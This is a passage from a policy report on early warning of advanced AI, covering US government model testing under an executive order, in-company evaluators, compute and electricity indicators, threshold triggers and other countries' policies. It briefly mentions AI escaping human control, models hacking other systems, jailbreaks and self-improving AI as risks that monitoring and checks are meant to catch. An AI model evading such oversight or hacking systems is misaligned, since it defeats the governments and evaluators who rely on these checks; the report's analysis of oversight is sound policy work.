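Economic use and compute investment are less dramatic signs but still useful. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment among the most robust signals, and forecasts of a specific year among the weakest. Spending and chip purchases are hard to fake on a large scale, but they are only inputs, and a company can spend $10 billion on a disappointing model.

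### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

Most of these indicators depend on outsiders being able to examine the models. Companies may keep the strongest models internal for months before anyone else knows what they can do, and a rival state may never reveal its own.

The United States began to address part of this problem on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

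The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence to release a model.

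Developers can decline to give the NSA access to their models, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of its assessment and may never learn the result. Without access, the NSA would presumably have to wait until a model was released to test it, which would be too late for early warning.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. For anyone worried about AGI, the order has another gap, because it counts the 30 days back from a release. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research would have no release date, so the government might not see the model at all unless the company volunteered it earlier.

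The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder to train models for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, and proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. However, an extra check may be hard to fit into 30 days.

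Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a more modest view of the framework. It says the main benefit is to give the government a head start on what is coming, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That head start would still be useful to a ministry that wants warning. But Semafor also cites a report that the vetting would cover only the most advanced products of American developers. A cheaper model, or a Chinese one, could then cross a dangerous threshold without being vetted.

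Some members of Congress want to make the reviews compulsory. In November, Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access before deployment and would extend the tests beyond cyber dangers to chemical, biological and radiological ones. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

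The government may also lack the capacity it needs. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The US centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

About three-quarters of the national security professionals surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rated model testing four or five out of five for effectiveness against catastrophic risks, a larger share than for any other measure. In written answers, however, some respondents complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on what companies told it. These comments do not show how many respondents agreed.

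### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see a model long before its release. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR examined the models in use during that period, so the assessment did not depend on a company planning a release.

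Insiders can also examine the evidence behind a company's public statements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses an Anthropic report on AI research automation. The reviewers had five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

These arrangements have since become closer. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI reached agreements for four outside organisations to work within set limits.

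A company can still restrict evaluators' access or end the arrangement, as the Associated Press notes. It would be most tempted to do so when a finding was likely to delay a valuable product. Evaluators who want to be invited back may also soften their conclusions, even without meaning to. A government could reduce both risks by requiring companies by law to give evaluators access and by paying the evaluators itself.

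External audits may provide another source of information. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety. The audit's value as a warning will depend on whether the auditors can report to the government as well as to the companies that pay them.

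### Chips, electricity and staff

A rival state will not invite evaluators in, so intelligence services have to infer what it is doing from things it cannot easily hide.

Electricity use is one warning sign. If each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that draws 150 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. Analysts can use such estimates to look for missing chips, as arms inspectors would. If many are unaccounted for, there may be a hidden site, or the chips may still be in boxes.

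Power use shows the size of a project but not its purpose, since the same building could be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. Changes in where researchers work and whether they publish can help distinguish the two. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. A group of AI researchers who stop publishing and move to the same remote city would deserve similar attention.

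None of this would reliably reveal a discovery that made AI much better without more chips or people, so a government that relies on counting data centres would probably miss it.

### Will there be a warning at all?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their 111 respondents whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system. The respondents split evenly, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident.

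In their written answers, respondents also said there was no process for acting on a warning that AI was escaping human control, and no agreed threshold or framework for deciding how to respond. Asked separately about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, the most common answer.

An even split among well-informed people is a good reason not to make every preparation depend on a warning. Assumption-based planning leads to the same conclusion, because work on anything that takes years to build has to start before the signs are clear. But the ministry can improve its response to a warning with fairly little effort by writing down who will meet, how soon, and what they may decide.

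### Should a threshold trigger action automatically?

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan. Their two examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Either should make planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a strategic response. AI has already passed professional exams, scored near the maximum on tests designed to stay difficult for years, and spread rapidly among consumers, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because people cannot specify the right threshold in advance, disagree about how much it matters once AI reaches it, and need to know the circumstances before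 choosing a response.

These positions are compatible, because a reassessment doesn't commit anyone to a particular action. But the history could also support the opposite lesson, since policy may have stayed the same because nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen once an AI passed a bar exam. Without such an agreement, people can easily explain afterwards why the latest threshold was not the important one.

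Both of RAND's examples show how hard it is to write a trigger. If one success is enough, AI has already reached the first trigger, because Claude Fable 5.2's agents built an operating system in eight days, a project that would presumably take human programmers far longer than a few weeks. If the trigger means succeeding half the time on tasks that take a person 80 hours, or two working weeks, models would reach it in about May 2027, based on METR's figures of 27 hours now and a doubling every 3.6 months.

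The second trigger depends on how "50 percent of research" is measured. Suppose AI completes nine tasks that would each take a person an hour, and a person completes one that takes 20 hours. AI has done 90 percent of the tasks but only 31 percent of the work measured in human hours. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would report the 31 percent figure.

Governments have also begun to react to capabilities since Sarma and colleagues wrote. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says Executive Order 14409 seems to be a reaction to the cyber risks of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service adds that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Governments can therefore act on a threshold that is not written down, but companies cannot prepare for one, and officials may have to invent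 the response in a few days.

The ministry should make responses automatic when they are cheap and easy to reverse, such as calling a meeting within a week or repeating a test. A minister should decide on anything expensive or dangerous, such as moving troops or cutting off a supplier.

The ministry also has to decide what happens if a review runs late. Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer may deploy its model if the government misses its deadline. That protects companies from slow officials, but it means an understaffed agency would let models through before finishing their reviews. For its own supply system, the ministry could choose the opposite rule and withdraw the system's permission to reroute convoys until the review is finished.

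### Four indicators for the ministry

The levels in this sample table are illustrative. The ministry would have to set its own after measuring where present systems stand.

| Indicator | Level | Data source | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planning after an unannounced change | AI beats trained staff in 15 of 20 exercises | The ministry's own exercises, every three months | Head of supply training | Review within 30 days whether an officer must approve every order |
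| AI research automation | Evaluators find a company improving its models at three times its earlier pace | Reports from evaluators inside companies | Chief scientist | Ask forecasters for new dates and reopen the data-centre decision within 30 days |
| Cyberattack | A model breaks into a copy of the supply records in 2 of 10 attempts | Tests by the national cyber agency | Head of network security | Count stocks by hand within 72 hours and repair the weakness |
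| A rival's computing power | Electricity use at its known AI sites doubles in a year | Satellite images and power data | Head of intelligence | Report within 60 days on what the sites are doing |

The ministry matches each response to what the indicator can show. It acts within days of a successful attack on a copy of the records, because that is direct evidence of a weakness. Electricity use is ambiguous, so the ministry only investigates further.

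Suppose the rival's electricity use doubles and sets off the alarm. Analysts investigate for 60 days and find that the new chips are running a popular shopping assistant. This false alarm took up some analysts' time, but it could have started a war if the agreed response had been to sabotage the sites.

False alarms are likely to be common because the events being watched for are rare. Suppose a rival starts a dangerous secret project in 5 years out of 100, and an indicator detects 80 percent of these projects but also goes off in 10 percent of the other years. It would produce four correct alarms and about nine or ten false ones, so each alarm would have only about a 30 percent chance of being right. That chance is easily high enough to justify a 60-day report, but far too low to justify an attack.

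The ministry could wait until a second indicator with the same error rates also raises an alarm before doing anything drastic. If the two indicators make their mistakes independently, about 77 percent of these joint alarms would be right, but the ministry would miss 36 percent of the dangerous projects instead of 20 percent. If both indicators relied on the same satellite images, their mistakes would not be independent, and the second would add much less.

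A missed alarm is harder to notice. Suppose a new AI system would beat the supply staff in 70 percent of all possible exercises, but the trigger requires 15 wins out of 20. By chance the system wins only 13, so nobody reviews the rules, and the ministry keeps planning as though its staff were still better. An enemy with the same system may already have recognized its advantage over human staff.

A system that good has a 58 percent chance of winning fewer than 15 times and so not setting off the alarm. Lowering the level to 13 cuts the chance of a missed alarm to 23 percent, but a system no better than the staff would then have a 13 percent chance of setting it off, up from 2 percent. Since the response is only a review, the ministry should probably accept the extra false alarms and choose 13. If the response were to let the system send convoys without approval, the ministry should keep the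 level at 15 or set it higher.

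## What governments have done so far

Real governments have relied more on studies, voluntary commitments and spending plans than on agreed triggers. Their documents rarely give a year for AGI, so outsiders have to use deadlines and budgets to infer when governments expect it. As with the ministry's data centre, we can ask whether these measures would still be worth having if AGI came much earlier or later than expected.

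### The Pentagon's futures committee

The clearest case is the American committee that section 1535 creates. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the department's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries responsible for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance.

The U.S. Congress told a Pentagon committee to forecast, "across multiple time horizons", the technologies that could lead to AGI, including frontier models, world models, software agents, brain-like computer chips and the infrastructure to run them. The committee must also study how adversaries' technology and doctrine may develop, and propose defenses against adversaries' AI. Its strategy for the Pentagon's own use of AI must include measurable goals that can guide budgets.

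The committee has to meet at least once every three months. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee then closes on December 31, 2027.

The secretary of defence had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, but nobody outside the government seems to know whether he did. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met, and no later announcement appears to have confirmed either. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce that it has formed the committee or that the committee has met, so the lack of news is only weak evidence of a delay. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

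Even if the committee starts on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no staff or budget, and its members already have demanding jobs. Basumallik and colleagues worry that members will delegate the work to subordinates, who can write a report that satisfies Congress but cannot settle the harder disagreements. They also point out that the committee will exist for 11 months after the report, long enough to start putting its findings into practice. The law sets no deliverable for those months, so Congress would have to keep asking for updates.

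The committee's work costs little and does not depend on one arrival date, because the forecasts cover several time horizons. Its closing date is harder to defend, because the middle forecast that the ministry used for its data centre, which has a 10th percentile of 2028, implies about a 90 percent chance that AGI will arrive after the committee has closed. Closing would do little harm if a permanent office took over the work. Otherwise the Pentagon would have to assemble the same expertise again, probably more hurriedly.

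### The 2027 defence bill

The US defence bill for fiscal year 2027 deals mostly with AI that already exists. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a Pentagon-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed", and security standards for those agents. It would also require the Pentagon to assess whether reliance on AI is eroding troops' essential skills. The AI part of the committee's summary does not mention AGI.

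The Senate version would also put the review process for autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House Armed Services Committee has its own text on autonomous systems and a section on deploying AI models rapidly. It is unclear whether the final bill will include the tiers of AGI that Representative Harrigan proposed in the House.

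Most of these provisions would make sense no matter when AGI arrived. A supply officer who can no longer plan a convoy without software is a weakness even if AI never improves again. Detailed rules on human judgment may become outdated sooner, because officers will have less time to approve each decision as machines speed up. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that such rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them.

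The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This is the largest bet on when very capable models will arrive. If they arrive within a few years, the government will benefit from having computers it controls. If they take until the 2040s, the first chips will be obsolete long before then, so the ministry's plan of doing the groundwork early and buying the chips late would suit this project too.

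The administration may not get the money. It put the request in a separate $350 billion package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called this method "risky and uncoordinated". Democrats will take control of both chambers in January (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), so Republicans have only a few weeks left to pass such a package on their own. In mid-November the defence bill and the Pentagon's regular funding were also unsettled, and in early December Congress was still debating whether to add stricter controls on AI chips to the defence bill.

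### The White House accord and task force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so it probably includes spam filters. A foreign planner could still easily mistake the change for an official finding that superintelligence has arrived. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition. The order does not require the White House to publish the proposal, and only Congress could make it law.

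On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier models. The companies committed themselves to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that tests whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

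The accord is voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Arnold & Porter warns that a signatory that breaks its commitments could still face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the financial regulator if it has misled investors.

The four layers do not depend on a forecast, since a model that hacks other companies needs controls whether or not anyone calls it AGI. But a voluntary promise is most likely to fail when it becomes hard to keep, and for an AI company that could be just when a rival seems about to reach AGI. The accord says its measures might later become law.

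A few days later, on October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. CNN (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. One of them is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, whose office also has a seat on section 1535's committee, so at least one person could pass findings between the two bodies.

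Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted a charter. At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force gave itself 120 days, until around February 12, 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees, which cover reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Michael leads the first, which is to develop ways for AI laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings.

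Such a warning channel is probably the most useful thing the task force could produce. It could start within months, which would help if general AI arrives early, and it would remain useful for decades. But someone has to run it after February, and a temporary task force is poorly suited to that. Representative Lori Trahan has criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

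Nobody in charge of these efforts wants a general slowdown. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI work, replied that unilateral disarmament was "the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, argued that adversaries would continue regardless. He also said the government would not simply take companies' word that their models were safe, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. American policy therefore combines racing with some outside checks, which will be hardest to maintain if the race is close.

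### China

China's leaders have endorsed AGI as a goal without setting a year for it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing AGI. Later documents put more weight on using AI. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI.

The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Because these targets are for adoption, China could meet both with models no better than today's.

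Military documents are similar. China's 2019 defence white paper describes intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and the proposals for the five-year plan call for faster progress in combining mechanised, networked and intelligent forces. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese military thinkers who expect combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Fast, narrow systems could bring that about without AGI. A supply officer who might face such forces should therefore start practising with shorter approval times before there is any news of a Chinese AGI.

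Outside experts disagree about whether Beijing is racing to AGI. SCSP's count of Chinese national programmes supports the view that it is. Some Chinese companies are open about their ambitions. For example, Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, argues that China's real strength is spreading "good enough" AI cheaply through its economy. In 2024 China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Its AI companies compete fiercely and make money in different ways, so they do not look much like a single state project. One gives models away to sell cloud computing, for example, while another earns most of its revenue from customers abroad.

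This is good evidence about what China does with AI today, but weaker evidence about what its leaders would do if they thought AGI was close. Chinese companies have also had trouble getting advanced chips, so they may favour cheap, widely used models partly because they cannot train the largest ones. If so, the emphasis on adoption could change once chip supply improves. Foreign intelligence services would probably learn more by watching who pays for the largest Chinese training runs than by reading adoption targets.

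Putting adoption first is a fairly safe policy when no one knows when AGI will arrive. A factory that uses AI agents benefits now and can switch to better models when they appear. The policy would look much worse if AGI came early and gave its first owner a decisive and lasting advantage, which is the assumption behind the American race to build it. China has also prepared for things to go wrong, at least in its official statements. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

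### Russia, the European Union and Britain

Russia's 2019 AI strategy, which covers the period to 2030, treats strong AI as a research problem and gives no date for it. Such research is sensible whether strong AI comes early or late, but without even a range of dates, the strategy gives officials little help in deciding what to prepare first.

At a conference on the EU budget in May 2025, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. She recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, which runs from 2021 to 2027, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The new date was about 24 years earlier.

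A group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the statement, because the Commission had relied partly on remarks by the heads of AI companies. The forecast is also too vague to score, even now that 2026 is nearly over. Current models reason better than most people about advanced mathematics and worse about many everyday jobs, so whether they "approach human reasoning" depends on which tasks are counted.

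The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. These powers are useful however soon general AI arrives. But the computing threshold will become outdated as training becomes more efficient, and the Commission will probably have to change it more than once.

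The British government has tried planning for AGI without predicting when it will arrive. In *AI 2030 Scenarios*, the Government Office for Science set out five futures for officials to test their policies against. In one, a large laboratory launches a service that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI falls short of expectations. The Canadian workshop also set out five futures, but gave less attention to slow progress.

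On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

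Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries agree on principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes some sense because most of the leading developers are abroad, where British law has limited reach. But it fits badly with his warning that AI may soon improve itself. If he is right, Britain would do better to begin drafting the law now, which it can do without other countries' consent.

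### International proposals

A week before Burnham's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That sets the deadline at November 2027.

That would be unusually fast. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, but the treaty opened for signature only in 1968 and took effect in 1970. A framework can be much looser than a treaty, so countries might finish one in time, but the inspections needed to enforce it would take longer. If the national security professionals' median of 2032 is right, countries would have about four years after the deadline to set up inspections. If AI systems become superhuman researchers in 2027, as some forecasters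 expect, they would arrive at about the same time as the framework.

Six countries and ten companies have signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Sharing alerts takes little effort and would help whenever general AI arrives, provided that the right companies send them. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

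OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call. A government that relied on only one of these documents for warnings would therefore miss at least one large American developer, as well as the Chinese developers. To cover them all, it would have to use both documents and probably negotiate separately with China.

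### Budgets in years, capabilities in months

Even a government with a good forecast may act too slowly to use it. Pentagon officials usually begin preparing a budget about two years before they can spend the money. If Congress then fails to agree on a new budget, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely holds spending at the old level and generally prevents new programmes from starting. Fiscal year 2025 was the first that the armed forces spent entirely under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee also complains that the Pentagon buys innovative technology too slowly.

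The Pentagon's plan for assessing its own AI is a good example of the problem. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, which became law in December 2025, gives a team until June 1, 2027, to write a standard framework for assessing models. The Pentagon then has until January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems. The table compares this schedule with METR's time horizon for the best public models. The last two rows extend the November 2026 figure at a fast and a slow rate.

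| Date | Stage of the plan | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Law takes effect | About 5 hours (measured) | About 5 hours (measured) |
| November 2026 | Team is working on the framework | 27 hours (measured) | 27 hours (measured) |
| June 2027 | Framework due | About 90 hours | About 50 hours |
| January 2028 | Assessments due | About 360 hours | About 100 hours |

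When the law took effect, the best models could do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an afternoon. By the time the Pentagon has to finish its first assessments, they may be able to do half of those that take two months. Even on the slower trend, the length of tasks they can do half the time will have grown about twentyfold. These figures mainly cover software, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so we can't tell from them how much better the Pentagon's own systems will be. But many test tasks chosen in early 2026 would probably be too easy in 2028.

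Moving too quickly also has risks. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress sometimes gives agencies deadlines they cannot meet, and a rushed framework might approve systems that nobody had tested against an adversary. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, nevertheless gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement so that it can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. That deadline passed in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due, so the Pentagon could be buying models under new rules before it has agreed how to judge them.

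The team can reduce the mismatch without a new law. It could first settle the parts of the framework that change slowly, such as who runs the tests, what records vendors must supply and how often a model needs retesting. It could replace the test tasks every three months. The law also requires the team to work out how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, which would save time when another agency has already tested the same model.

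One gap would remain, because the law requires assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year. A model that 40 officers use to plan fuel deliveries for an entire force would be exempt, no matter how capable it became.
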